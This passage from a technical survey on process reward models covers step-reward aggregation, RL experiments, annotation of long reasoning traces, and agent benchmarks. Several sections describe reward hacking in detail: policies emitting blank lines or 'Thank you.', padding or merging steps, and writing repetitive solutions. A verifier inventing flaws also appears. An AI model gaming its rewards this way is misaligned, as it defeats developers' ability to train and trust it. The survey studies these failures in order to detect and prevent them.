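| 3 (discussion) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (calculation) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (calculation) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (calculation) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (calculation) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (calculation) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
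| 9 (calculation) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The PRM's scores are reasonable, but summing them produces a misleading training signal. The discussion steps get large positive returns even though the solution fails, and every calculation step gets a negative return, including the sound fourth step. A policy trained on many such solutions learns to discuss problems without solving them.

### Scoring a solution by its worst step

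In the padding example, taking the minimum instead of the sum gives both solutions 0.9, so adding steps no longer raises the reward. The minimum also matches how developers often use a PRM in best-of-N selection, where one bad step is enough to give a solution a low score.

Cheng and colleagues built their method, PURE, on this rule. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score as its return, and later steps receive 0. To fit this into existing software, they keep the sum but first multiply each reward by a weight:

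*r*ᵢ* = *r*ᵢ × exp(−*r*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(−*r*ⱼ/*T*)

The weights add up to 1, and lower scores get larger weights. When *T* is very small, almost all the weight falls on the worst step, so the sum approaches the minimum score. The last column of the table uses *T* = 1, which approximates the minimum only loosely. Even so, every return is negative, and the lowest belongs to step 5, the first incorrect step. The experiments used *T* = 0.1, which comes much closer to a true minimum.

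Three Qwen models were each trained on about 8,000 MATH problems in three separate ways: with answer checks only, with a PRM only, and with the PRM plus answer checks on a random tenth of the problems. The PRM was trained on the human labels in PRM800K. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition-level problems.

| Policy | Before RL | Answer checks | PRM | PRM and 10% answer checks |
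|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The PRM alone did about as well as checking every answer, and the policy needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on 500 MATH problems. This is the main attraction of process rewards in RL, since a PRM can also score attempts at problems that have no answer key. With summed rewards, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, with or without answer checks. By step 80, average accuracy was about 30%, well below the model's starting accuracy.

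The advantage of combining both rewards is less certain than the table suggests. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of it comes from AMC23, a set of 40 problems, where the combined version solved 33 and the other two solved 24 each. The three versions' averages on the other four sets are within one point of one another. For the two other policies, combining the rewards still beats answer checks by more than three points when AMC23 is excluded. The researchers also reported the best saved checkpoint from each run, which makes a run that does well for a while and then collapses look better than it should.

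### Products, averages and progress

A developer could also use the product of the step scores as the reward, but this penalises long solutions, so the policy would learn to write fewer steps. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) correct for this in *PSPO* by taking the *t*-th root of the product, where *t* is the number of steps. They trained their reward model on human step labels for 8,504 solutions, mostly to problems about numerical statements in text.

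With the root, a solution whose steps all score 0.9 gets 0.9 at any length. However, a policy can reduce the effect of a mistake by adding high-scoring steps. A solution with two steps at 0.95 and one at 0.1 scores 0.45, and seven more steps at 0.95 would raise this to 0.76. Li and colleagues also multiply the result by a curve that can favour a moderate number of steps. This limits padding, but the developer has to decide in advance how long a good solution should be.

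Another approach is to reward progress, meaning the change each step makes in the chance of success. A filler step then gets a reward of about zero, so summing the step rewards doesn't encourage padding. Suppose a policy has a 20% chance of solving a problem, which rises to 60% after one useful step and 100% after another. Each of these steps gets a reward of 0.4, and the total stays at 0.8 however many empty remarks come between them.

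In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a related idea to label steps. They point out that ordinary Monte Carlo labelling can give the same label to a step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% and one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. One version of their method labels a step as good only if the chance of success after the step, divided by the chance before it, exceeds a threshold. A developer needs many continuations and a known answer to estimate those chances.

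The neutral rating in human labels is a rough substitute. OpenAI's annotators gave it to correct steps that made no progress. If neutral steps received a reward of 0, padding a solution with them would not increase the total reward, even if step rewards were summed. The way neutral steps are scored could therefore matter much more in RL than it did in best-of-N selection, although annotators won't always agree on which steps are neutral.

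### How policies exploit a PRM

Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step removes the reward for padding, but it also encourages the model to attempt very little, because every extra step is another chance of a low score.

At step 270 of Cheng and colleagues' PRM-only training, the PRM's reward rose sharply while the share of correct answers fell. The policy had begun to output "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. This kind of PRM processes text from left to right and scores each step without information about whether another step follows. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error, so it received a high score. Raising a reward model's score without improving what the score is meant to measure is called reward hacking. It eventually happened in all of their PRM-only runs.

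They found another exploit while testing a different baseline, which subtracted the average step reward of other solutions once for every step. Solutions with more steps therefore lost more reward, and the policy learned to put everything into one very long step, so that the PRM gave only one score. They replaced this with a token-level baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

Gadetsky and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 on the same three policies, with three runs for each combination of policy and reward. They compared a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K with the one they had trained without labels. The policies hacked the human-trained PRM in every run. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so in fewer than 50 training steps, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model took several hundred. After the collapse, the policies typically output a blank line, which earned a reward of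 about 0.65.

The exploit works because, under the minimum rule, a blank line scoring 0.65 outranks any full solution whose worst step scores lower. On hard problems, that will include most genuine attempts.

The unlabelled PRM was more robust. Neither of the two mathematics-trained policies hacked it during training. Qwen2.5-7B did at around step 100, though more mildly. Asked for the sum of the values of *n* for which |2*n* − 7| = 3, it listed the two cases, 2*n* − 7 = 3 and 2*n* − 7 = −3, and stopped without giving the sum. The step is correct, and the PRM gave it a score of 0.99.

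To find out why, the researchers trained another PRM in the same way as the human-trained one, but with labels from their unlabelled PRM instead of human labels. The blank responses disappeared, and Qwen2.5-7B instead wrote its whole solution as one long step. The pattern of labels therefore seems to affect which exploits work, though the researchers don't identify the exact cause. Annotators seldom reject the first line of a solution, so a PRM trained on their ratings may have had too few examples of bad openings to learn to recognise them.

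This evidence comes from one dataset of short GPT-4 solutions, where most labels stop at the first error, so it doesn't show that human labels are bad for RL in general. Some of these exploits are also easy to block. For example, a program can give 0 to any response without a final answer, even without an answer key. Cheng and colleagues used no format reward, so they had no such check against blank responses. This rule wouldn't stop a policy from putting a whole solution into one step, however.

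### Answer checks as an anchor

Checking some final answers rewards the policy for continuing to solve problems. In the PURE experiments, answer checks on 800 of the 8,000 problems prevented the collapse at step 270 and produced the best results. Gadetsky and colleagues could not reproduce this benefit. With the same share of answer checks, all three policies still hacked the human-trained PRM, and in one run with the smallest policy the hacking began earlier than it had without the checks.

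Gadetsky and colleagues built their PRMs on a general 14-billion-parameter model, while the PRM in PURE came from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. For PRM-only training, they also used twice PURE's learning rate, which may be part of the reason their policies collapsed sooner. Both groups used the same learning rate when they added answer checks, so it can't explain the difference between those results.

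Checking a tenth of the answers might not stop a model from exploiting the PRM. Suppose honest attempts average 0.5 from the PRM and half of them are right. If a right answer adds 1 point when checked, checking 10% of the problems raises the honest average by only 0.05, to 0.55. A blank line gets 0.65 from the PRM and nothing from the checks, so it still scores higher. If the developer checks every answer, honest attempts average 1.0 and score higher than the blank line. The share of answers that need checking therefore depends on the PRM's score for the exploit, which developers usually learn only after the exploit appears.

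Answer checks can also reward bad behaviour. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the PRM's share of the combined reward, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at training step 365. Five steps earlier, it had started to write long, highly repetitive solutions that the checking program still accepted as correct. The PRM didn't penalise them either, because its training data contained nothing like them. When the researchers gave no reward to repetitive solutions, the policy learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed.

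### When the policy moves away from the labelled traces

Reward hacking results partly from drift in the policy's traces. A PRM learns from labelled traces that an earlier model wrote, and RL then changes how the policy writes. The PRM makes more errors as the new traces become less like the labelled ones.

Drift can also do harm when the policy is improving. A policy might learn to correct its own false steps, as current reasoning models do. A PRM trained on PRM800K, which has few examples of this, may give both the false step and its correction a low score and so discourage self-correction.

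Developers usually limit drift by penalizing the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of the original. Lambert considers such restraints necessary in RL with a learned reward, since the reward is at best a proxy for what the developer wants. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to traces like those the PRM was trained on, but limits how much the policy can learn. Both PURE and the 2026 repeat used a weak penalty, which did not prevent reward hacking.

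Another remedy is to keep retraining the PRM on the policy's latest traces. PRIME, the method that derives step rewards from outcome labels, does this throughout training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), this keeps the rewards calibrated to the current policy and reduces hacking. It needs no annotators because a program can check every new answer, but this limits it to problems with an answer key. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, the PRIME model averaged 48.9% on the five test sets, compared with 48.3% for their own policy trained on answer checks alone. The two models had different training data, but the figures don't show a large gain.

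A developer can also drop the PRM and estimate the value of each step directly. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes VinePPO, which has the current policy continue from each step several times and averages the results. The estimates can't go out of date because they come from the policy being trained, but generating the continuations takes a lot of computation.

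STEPWISER (Xiong and colleagues) also reduces the pressure on the reward model, by using its step judge to select training data for the policy instead of rewarding the policy's steps. This resembles best-of-N followed by fine-tuning. The policy can still pick up the judge's errors, but only from solutions it already writes, and no long series of updates pushes it towards whatever the judge overrates.

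### Fresh human labels and early stopping

The most direct way to address drift is to have annotators label the policy's current solutions, but they can't label all of them. A PURE run generates 512 solutions per training step, or 256,000 over 500 training steps. If each solution has ten reasoning steps and annotators spend 30 seconds on each, labelling them all would take more than 21,000 hours. Labelling a sample of 200 solutions after every 50 training steps would take about 170 hours in all.

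The most useful solutions to label are those that the PRM scores highly despite a wrong answer, which OpenAI also selected for PRM800K. During RL, the policy produces many of them. Where there is no answer key, a developer could sample from the highest-scoring solutions and include some that are unusually short, long or repetitive. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Gadetsky and colleagues collected new human labels during training, so it is unclear how well this works. Cheng and colleagues name repeated retraining of the PRM as an important next step, but Lightman and colleagues found that retraining a small PRM between rounds of data selection was unstable and brought no improvement.

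Human review of samples is also too slow to catch a sudden collapse. A policy that goes wrong within the first five or 50 training steps can be useless before anyone reads a sample, so the monitoring has to be automated. In the runs by Gadetsky and colleagues, the signs of hacking were a jump in the PRM's reward, much shorter solutions, and a rapid move away from the original policy. A developer can measure all three without an answer key. The clearest signal is a drop in accuracy as the reward rises, which a developer can detect with a small set of problems with known answers, used only for monitoring.

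Stopping training before the policy hacks the PRM can yield a useful model. The smallest policy averaged 45.8% on three test sets at its last checkpoint before it hacked the human-trained PRM, compared with 43.2% after training on answer checks. It averaged 47.3% with the unlabelled PRM, which it never hacked. Early stopping could not recover Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because it collapsed before the software had saved a checkpoint.

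### Why DeepSeek gave up on PRMs

DeepSeek tried process rewards early in its work on R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several AI projects developed, lists DeepSeek's reasons. Outside well-structured problems, reasoning doesn't divide neatly into small steps, and even when it does, each step is difficult to check. A reward model for steps also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it complicates the whole process.

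DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with fixed rules instead of a PRM, and it solved 77.9% of the problems in the 2024 AIME competition, so strong results on mathematics with known answers don't require a PRM. Guo and colleagues also warn that a reward from a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. For tasks they could not score reliably with rules, they used human-written or human-checked examples and limited RL to a few hundred steps.

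Later work supports some of these objections more than others. Steps are hard to define, but methods for defining them have improved. Xiong and colleagues saw that splitting text at double line breaks often separated an equation from the sentence introducing it. They taught the policy to divide its work into single-purpose chunks without making it worse at solving problems. Letting the policy divide its own work suits a judge that selects data, but in RL against a PRM it could give the policy another way to exploit the reward, since policies have already learned to merge all their steps into one.

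The claim that hacking is inevitable is too strong if it means that every run will fail, because two policies showed no sign of it in more than 500 steps of training against the unlabelled PRM. But these were short runs with small models, and a longer run gives a policy more time to find an exploit. The objection to retraining is about cost, and DeepSeek's own later work is instructive on that point.

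### DeepSeekMath-V2: rewards from a proof checker

DeepSeek returned to learned rewards for proofs, which fixed rules can't score. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to check proofs, then used its scores to train a proof-writing model.

They collected 17,503 problems that require a proof and had a model write solutions. Mathematical experts scored each proof in a random sample as a whole, without labeling individual steps. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0.

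The checker, which the researchers call a verifier, reads a proof, writes a summary of any problems and gives a score. They used RL to train it to match the experts' scores, with a reward of 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* is the expert's score and *s*′ is the verifier's. But when a proof was flawed, the verifier could still get the full reward by giving the right score and justifying it with an invented flaw.

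To close this loophole, experts also rated the verifier's written analyses. The researchers used these ratings to train a meta-verifier, which judges whether the reported problems exist and justify the verifier's score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's proof scores remained as accurate as before.

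The proof writer had to submit a proof and an assessment of it. Its reward, leaving out a check of the format, was

*R* = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-score × quality of self-analysis).

If the verifier scores a proof 0, a writer that gave itself a perfect score gets no reward, because its self-score has an accuracy of 0. A writer that gave itself 0 and correctly explained the flaw gets 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1. The writer therefore gets the most reward by fixing every flaw it can and reporting any it can't fix.

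As the proof-writing model improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the researchers retrained the verifier on the model's new proofs. Each round required less human work, as the table shows.

| What received a label | Who or what gave it | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| First set of proofs | Experts | The whole proof |
| The verifier's analyses | Experts | The whole analysis |
| New proofs in earlier rounds | Experts, with problems suggested by the verifier | The whole proof |
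| New proofs in the last two rounds | The verifier and meta-verification | The whole proof |
| The writer's output during RL | The verifier | The whole proof and the self-analysis |

In the automatic procedure, the verifier analyses each proof many times, and meta-verification checks every problem the verifier reports. If meta-verification confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a genuine problem, the proof gets a score of 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. They report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement.

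The strongest evidence for the verifier comes from expert-graded proofs. Using a large amount of computation to search for and check proofs, DeepSeekMath-V2 fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. These results would be unlikely if the writer had learned to exploit the verifier's errors. DeepSeekMath-V2 also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but its own verifier graded those proofs.

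Whole-proof scores avoid the problem of defining a step, and the written analysis can still show where an argument fails. Retraining, which DeepSeek had once cited as a drawback of PRMs, became a central part of the method. Shao and colleagues did not train a version with step labels, so it is unknown whether those labels would have worked better.

Once experts are no longer involved, repeated checking is the main protection against a missed flaw, and how well it works depends on why the verifier misses the flaw. If each analysis has an independent 20% chance of finding a flaw, 64 analyses will almost certainly find it. But if the verifier never detects that type of flaw, more analyses won't help, and the flawed proof enters the next round of training with a score of 1. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other while performance by independent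 standards stagnates or declines. Sending experts only the unclear cases would not reveal this problem, because the verifier does not mark these proofs as unclear. A developer would also need experts to grade a random sample of the proofs that passed every check.

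## How are long traces and work outside mathematics annotated?

PRM800K's annotators mostly labelled short solutions, in which the model seldom corrected its mistakes. The first-error rule suits such solutions because the steps after a mistake usually build on it. Current reasoning models often try an idea, reject it and recover, so much of the useful work in their traces can come after the first error.

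### Labelling an error that the model repairs

Suppose a reasoning model writes this for the pencil problem:

1. Four rows of 6 pencils make 26 pencils.
2. 26 − 5 = 21.
3. Wait, 4 × 6 is 24, not 26.
4. 24 − 5 = 19.
5. The answer is 19.

An annotator could label these steps in at least three ways:

| Step | First-error rule | Each step by itself | Labels that track repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (false total) | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect, repaired at step 3 |
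| 2 (subtraction from 26) | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect |
| 3 (retraction) | Incorrect | Correct | Correct |
| 4 (subtraction from 24) | Incorrect | Correct | Correct |
| 5 (answer) | Incorrect | Correct | Correct |

The first-error column follows DeepMind's version of the rule, which would train a PRM to score correcting a mistake as low as making one. OpenAI's version would leave steps 2 to 5 unlabelled, so the PRM would not be trained on the correction. Judging each step on its own marks step 2 as correct, although it only carries the wrong total forward.

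The last column uses two rules from *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025), a study of PRMs for long traces. A step is incorrect if it builds on an earlier error ("error propagation"), and correct if it fixes the error or starts a new, sound approach ("error cessation"). Hard2Verify's annotators, who rejected only steps that contained a mistake or depended on one, would probably have given the same labels.

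Those two rules don't include the note about where the repair happens, but it would be useful for fine-tuning. A developer could exclude steps 1 and 2 from the loss and train the policy only on steps 3 to 5, without anyone having to write the correction.

Tracking repairs also affects how a developer should combine step scores. Step 1 is still false after the model retracts it, so multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest one would give the whole solution a low score. Yang and colleagues instead rank solutions by the score of the last step, which under their rules estimates whether the reasoning is sound by the end.

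To see how existing PRMs handle repairs, they collected solutions with right answers, some with no errors and others with errors that the model had corrected. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B classified 98% of the error-free solutions as correct, but only 88% of the repaired ones. For a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels, the figures were 79% and 27%. Some of this drop may be reasonable, since the repaired solutions contain false steps.

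Yang and colleagues then had a reasoning model apply their two rules to long traces, and trained a PRM on the resulting 1.7 million samples. They tested it on 800 solutions labelled by a combination of OpenAI's o1 model and people. Their PRM accepted 81% of the correct steps, and 85% of the steps it accepted were correct. A PRM trained on PRM800K accepted 96% of the correct steps, but more than a third of the steps it accepted were wrong. The comparison somewhat favours the new PRM, because a model helped label both its training data and the test solutions.

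Repairs also distort Monte Carlo labels, and Xie and colleagues' correction for repaired steps removes part of this distortion. On PRM800K's test set, it raised agreement with the human labels from 61–67% to 67–71%, depending on which model wrote the continuations. The largest gains came with general-purpose models rather than ones specialised in mathematics.

Monte Carlo labeling also takes more compute as traces get longer. Yang and colleagues used about 23,000 GPU hours to label nearly a million steps this way. When they had two different models write the continuations, only 79% of the labels matched, and the match rate fell as solutions got longer.

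### Cutting a long trace into pieces

A person can't easily label hundreds of short fragments, so researchers usually group them into chunks first. Xiong and colleagues gave a language model three rules for grouping them. Each chunk must serve one purpose, its lines must form a continuous argument, and a new chunk must begin when the work moves to a new phase, such as from solving an equation to checking the answer.

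In their example, a model simplifies a fraction with complex numbers. Splitting at double line breaks cuts this work into five pieces, one of which reads only "Similarly, for the second term, we have:". Nobody could judge that piece as right or wrong. Under the three rules, all five pieces belong to one chunk.

The same example also shows a drawback of larger chunks. The model expands the top of the fraction correctly, but then simplifies *z* − *i* + 2, where *z* = *x* + *yi*, to (*x* + 2) + *yi*. The last term should be (*y* − 1)*i*. A single label for the chunk would be "incorrect", and the PRM could not learn from that label that the first calculation was sound.

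He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, found a way to keep both levels of detail. Their benchmark, DeltaBench, contains 1,236 long traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. A program split each trace at double line breaks, and GPT-4 grouped the pieces into sections, each covering one subtask, and summarised them. The traces average 16 sections. For each section, annotators answered four questions:

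- Does it introduce a new strategy?
- Does it help to reach the right answer?
- Does it contain an error? If so, they gave the first wrong step, an explanation and a correction.
- Does the model reflect on its earlier work here, and is the reflection correct?

DeltaBench records separately whether a section is correct and whether it is useful. A sound calculation in an abandoned approach can be correct but useless, and the separate labels let a developer decide whether to keep it. Fine-tuning on all such sections would teach the policy to write long traces, but deleting them all would remove examples of how to recognise that an approach isn't working.

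About 27% of the sections were redundant, and about 68% of the reflections didn't lead to the right answer. He et al. looked for traces that were likely to contain errors, so these shares may be lower in ordinary traces. Newer models may also reflect more effectively.

Each trace cost about $15 to annotate. At that price, annotating as many solutions as PRM800K contains would cost more than $1.1 million. The traces average only about 4,400 tokens, so annotating one of tens of thousands of tokens would probably cost several times as much. Three annotators worked on each trace, two reviewers checked it, and five algorithm specialists made spot checks. Most of the annotators had master's degrees in the subject they judged, and some had doctorates. The researchers gave annotators overlapping sets of traces to measure consistency but did not publish an agreement rate.

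DeltaBench was hard for the PRMs of early 2025. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had an F1 score of 29.2 for finding the wrong sections, and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 26.4. GPT-4-turbo did best among the general-purpose models, with 40.8. The PRMs' F1 scores depend heavily on the cut-off below which a section counts as wrong, and a different cut-off raised the smaller PRM's result to 46.5. It is more informative to check whether the section a PRM scores lowest contains an error, which requires no cut-off. For the smaller PRM, it did in 49% of the traces.

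General-purpose models also became less accurate as traces grew longer. The PRMs scored lower overall, but their accuracy changed less with length, probably because they judge one section at a time instead of the whole trace at once.

### Judging private reasoning by the written solution

Developers could avoid much of this work if the quality of the written solution were a good guide to the private reasoning behind it. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *ReasonFlux-PRM*. They had PRMs score 59,000 traces written by a Gemini model, selected the 1,000 traces each PRM scored highest, and fine-tuned the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on each selection. The table shows the percentage of problems each version solved. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

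| Selection of the 1,000 traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.7 | 20.0 | 68.4 | 34.8 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, from the reasoning | 13.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, from the reasoning | 33.3 | 26.7 | 77.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, from the written solution | 36.7 | 26.7 | 77.8 | 40.9 |
| By hand (s1k) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 78.8 | 41.4 |

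The Math-Shepherd PRM chose worse data than random selection did. The larger Qwen PRM chose much better data, and did slightly better when given only the written solutions, with one more problem solved on AIME 2024, four on MATH and about three on GPQA. This small difference suggests that a developer loses little by ignoring the private reasoning when choosing traces with this PRM.

Zou and colleagues attribute the difference to the form of the two texts. In its private reasoning, a model branches, returns to earlier steps and revises assumptions, while its written solution is linear and polished, like the solutions most PRMs are trained on. They built a PRM for both, without human step labels. One part of its training signal measures how closely each reasoning step resembles the matching step in the written solution. On its own, this would penalise a sensible idea that the model tried and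 rejected, because the written solution leaves it out. To correct for that, a second part uses GPT-4o to judge whether the step is logically sound. A third part measures how well the step fits the one before it.

The researchers report that data chosen by the resulting 7-billion-parameter PRM was better for fine-tuning than both the hand-picked set and data chosen by the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM. But the people who picked that set by hand chose good problems without checking every step, so the result doesn't show that the PRM can replace step annotation.

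### Science and logic

Outside mathematics, a step can be wrong because the model doesn't know enough about the world. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, built a benchmark of 3,595 solutions in four sciences and five types of logical reasoning. It still uses the first-error rule, but annotators also had to name the type of error and explain it:

- **Knowledge-based errors** bring in a false claim from outside the problem.
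- **Factual errors** contradict the problem itself. If the problem states that John lives in New York, a step that places him in London is a factual error.
- **Computational errors** are mistakes in arithmetic.
- **Logical errors** are conclusions that don't follow from the available information.

A fifth category covers everything else. The mix of errors varies by field. Knowledge-based errors make up 43.5% of errors in biology, and computational errors make up 46.5% in chemistry. In every type of logical reasoning, more than 80% of errors are logical, partly because some of the source datasets were designed to avoid problems that need outside knowledge.

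For the science problems, the annotators had a bachelor's degree in the subject. An annotation company recruited graduates for the logic problems. All annotators had to pass a test, and they could skip a solution if they felt they knew too little. They earned $2 per solution and spent about ten minutes on each, or 44 seconds per step. That pace is close to PRM800K's and much faster than Hard2Verify's 16 minutes per step.

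Three annotators labelled each solution separately. If they disagreed, they read one another's labels and reasons, and could change their own label or argue against the others. If they still disagreed, they read the counterarguments and decided once more. Sun and colleagues discarded a solution if there were still no two annotators who agreed, or if its answer was wrong but the annotators had found no error. They discarded about 15% of solutions in total, half the share that ProcessBench lost when its annotators voted without discussion. The discussion may partly explain this, although the problems also differ.

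The table shows how often all three annotators agreed and how well three models located the first error, measured by F1 calculated as on ProcessBench. VersaPRM has 8 billion parameters, and its training data go beyond mathematics. Gemini 3.8 Flash is a general-purpose model, tested without extended reasoning.

| Field | All three annotators agreed (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | VersaPRM | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
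|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 87.2 | 48.7 | 31.0 | 67.6 |
| Chemistry | 82.4 | 40.8 | 22.4 | 55.3 |
| Computer science | 81.0 | 46.2 | 23.3 | 69.4 |
| Biology | 76.2 | 33.6 | 44.3 | 61.6 |
| Inductive reasoning | 92.1 | 35.8 | 39.3 | 76.0 |
| Abductive reasoning | 81.1 | 8.5 | 40.0 | 71.3 |
| Analogical reasoning | 79.1 | 49.4 | 54.2 | 55.2 |
| Deductive reasoning | 76.2 | 36.7 | 11.3 | 48.3 |
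| Mixed reasoning | 72.0 | 36.7 | 41.0 | 69.0 |

The nine agreement rates average about 81%, but the paper gives 76.4% for the whole benchmark and doesn't explain the difference. The nine rates also appear to include agreement reached after discussion, whereas ProcessBench's rates come from the first three separate votes. The higher rates here are therefore not evidence that science and logic are easier to annotate. As in ProcessBench, annotators agreed less often about solutions with an error. In biology, all three agreed on 69.6% of these solutions.

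The two PRMs did much worse in these fields than on mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B averaged 37.4 across the nine fields, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench, but was the best of the 13 PRMs tested. Its lowest score was in abductive reasoning, where a solver looks for the deepest cause of an observation. There it accepted 83% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 4.5% of the faulty ones. VersaPRM averaged 34.1, more than most PRMs that are much better at mathematics, so training on other subjects helps.

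PRMs had the most trouble with knowledge-based errors. The four best PRMs missed 67% of these on average, compared with 53% of all errors. A PRM trained only on mathematics has little chance to learn which claims about cells or chemical bonds are false, even if it follows arguments well.

General-purpose models missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms. GPT-5.5 averaged 50.1, and in 42% of the faulty solutions it reported an error before the one the annotators marked. Some of these reports could be real errors that the annotators overlooked, since a recent graduate with only ten minutes may miss something that a strong model detects. Specialists would have to review a sample of the early reports to find out. Letting GPT-5.5 reason at length before answering raised its average to 58.9, while Gemini 3.8 Flash improved only from 63.8 to 64.4.

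Nearly all of these problems have a reference answer, and many are multiple-choice questions. In medicine and law, the correct label may also depend on time and place. A treatment step might follow a guideline that a newer one has replaced, and a legal step might rely on a ruling that doesn't apply in the client's country. Annotators would need to know which date and jurisdiction to assume, and would have to relabel the traces when the rules changed.

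### Code

Tests can show that a program is faulty, as an answer key can show that a final answer is wrong, but they don't show where the reasoning went wrong. For the 373 programming traces in DeltaBench, the researchers ran the code in an isolated environment and had a language model judge the result. Annotators, including 18 people with master's degrees in computer science, then looked for the errors in the reasoning.

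Only 11.8% of the errors were programming errors, such as broken syntax or mismatched data types. Flawed reasoning accounted for 21.5%, errors of form (such as wrong symbols or poor formatting) for 16.7%, and misunderstandings for 12.6%. A compiler or a test can catch many of the programming errors, so annotators are most useful for the others, such as a misread requirement that the tests don't cover.

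Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 23.8 on these traces, lower than on DeltaBench's mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology or general reasoning problems. GPT-4-turbo scored 43.1.

### Agents that use tools

An agent is a model that acts as well as writes, for example by searching the web, running commands or changing a customer's booking. Each step is an action, and it can be wrong even if every statement in it is true. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent runs. The tasks included answering questions from several sources, using software tools and serving customers under a company's rules.

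The ratings are +1, 0 and −1, as in OpenAI's work, but they have different meanings. A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task. It gets 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, such as opening a sensible web address that turns out to be dead. It gets −1 if the agent misreads a result, invents evidence, breaks a rule or repeats a failed action without changing its approach. In one run, the agent mistakenly accepted a user's claim without using the available tool to check it.

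The neutral rating matters more for tool use than for mathematics because the result of a tool call is often unpredictable. Treating every unsuccessful search as an error would penalise the agent for gathering necessary information.

After an error, annotators also gave −1 to every step that depended on it, until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to an unrelated part of the task. This rule is similar to those for repaired errors in mathematics, but agents can't undo some actions. For example, an agent may admit that it deleted the wrong file but be unable to restore it. Labels for agents should therefore distinguish mistakes the agent only noticed from those whose effects it also undid.

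The annotators had at least a bachelor's degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models. Two people labelled each run. They agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.767, and resolved their disagreements by discussion. However, both could see official solutions and labels suggested by DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Fan and colleagues had added these because annotators often disagreed on complex tasks in early trials.

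The final labels matched each model's suggestions only 67% to 72% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign that annotators judged independently. This shows that annotators didn't simply copy one model, but two people who read the same suggestions may still make the same mistakes, which could inflate their agreement rate. Having some annotators label the runs without suggestions would give a fairer estimate.

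Between 3.8% and 14.0% of the steps in successful runs were bad, depending on the type of task, so a developer who fine-tunes on every successful run will teach the policy some wrong actions. Choosing runs by their share of correct steps would be worse. Qwen3-4B, the weakest agent, had a relatively high share because it gave up early on difficult tasks and so had fewer chances to make mistakes.

*CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, instead counts a step as correct if it contributes to the run's success. It includes bad actions from successful runs and good ones from failed runs. The researchers considered redundant actions less harmful than incorrect ones, and annotators found them much harder to identify reliably.

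In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators classified 2,264 actions as aligned, meaning within what the user wanted, or as one of three types of misalignment. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.84. One experienced annotator had already removed uninformative actions, such as waiting or clicking on an empty part of the screen. If these actions were often hard to classify, agreement on complete runs would be lower.

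People agree more easily on whether a run succeeded than on whether the agent worked well. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared automatic judges with human labels and found lower agreement on process than on outcome in all three settings. The researchers attribute this to the greater subjectivity of process labels. But outcomes can also be hard to judge. An expert reviewed 30 runs that another benchmark's annotators had marked as successful and found that 8 had failed. In one, the agent had to find an item illustrated with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot.

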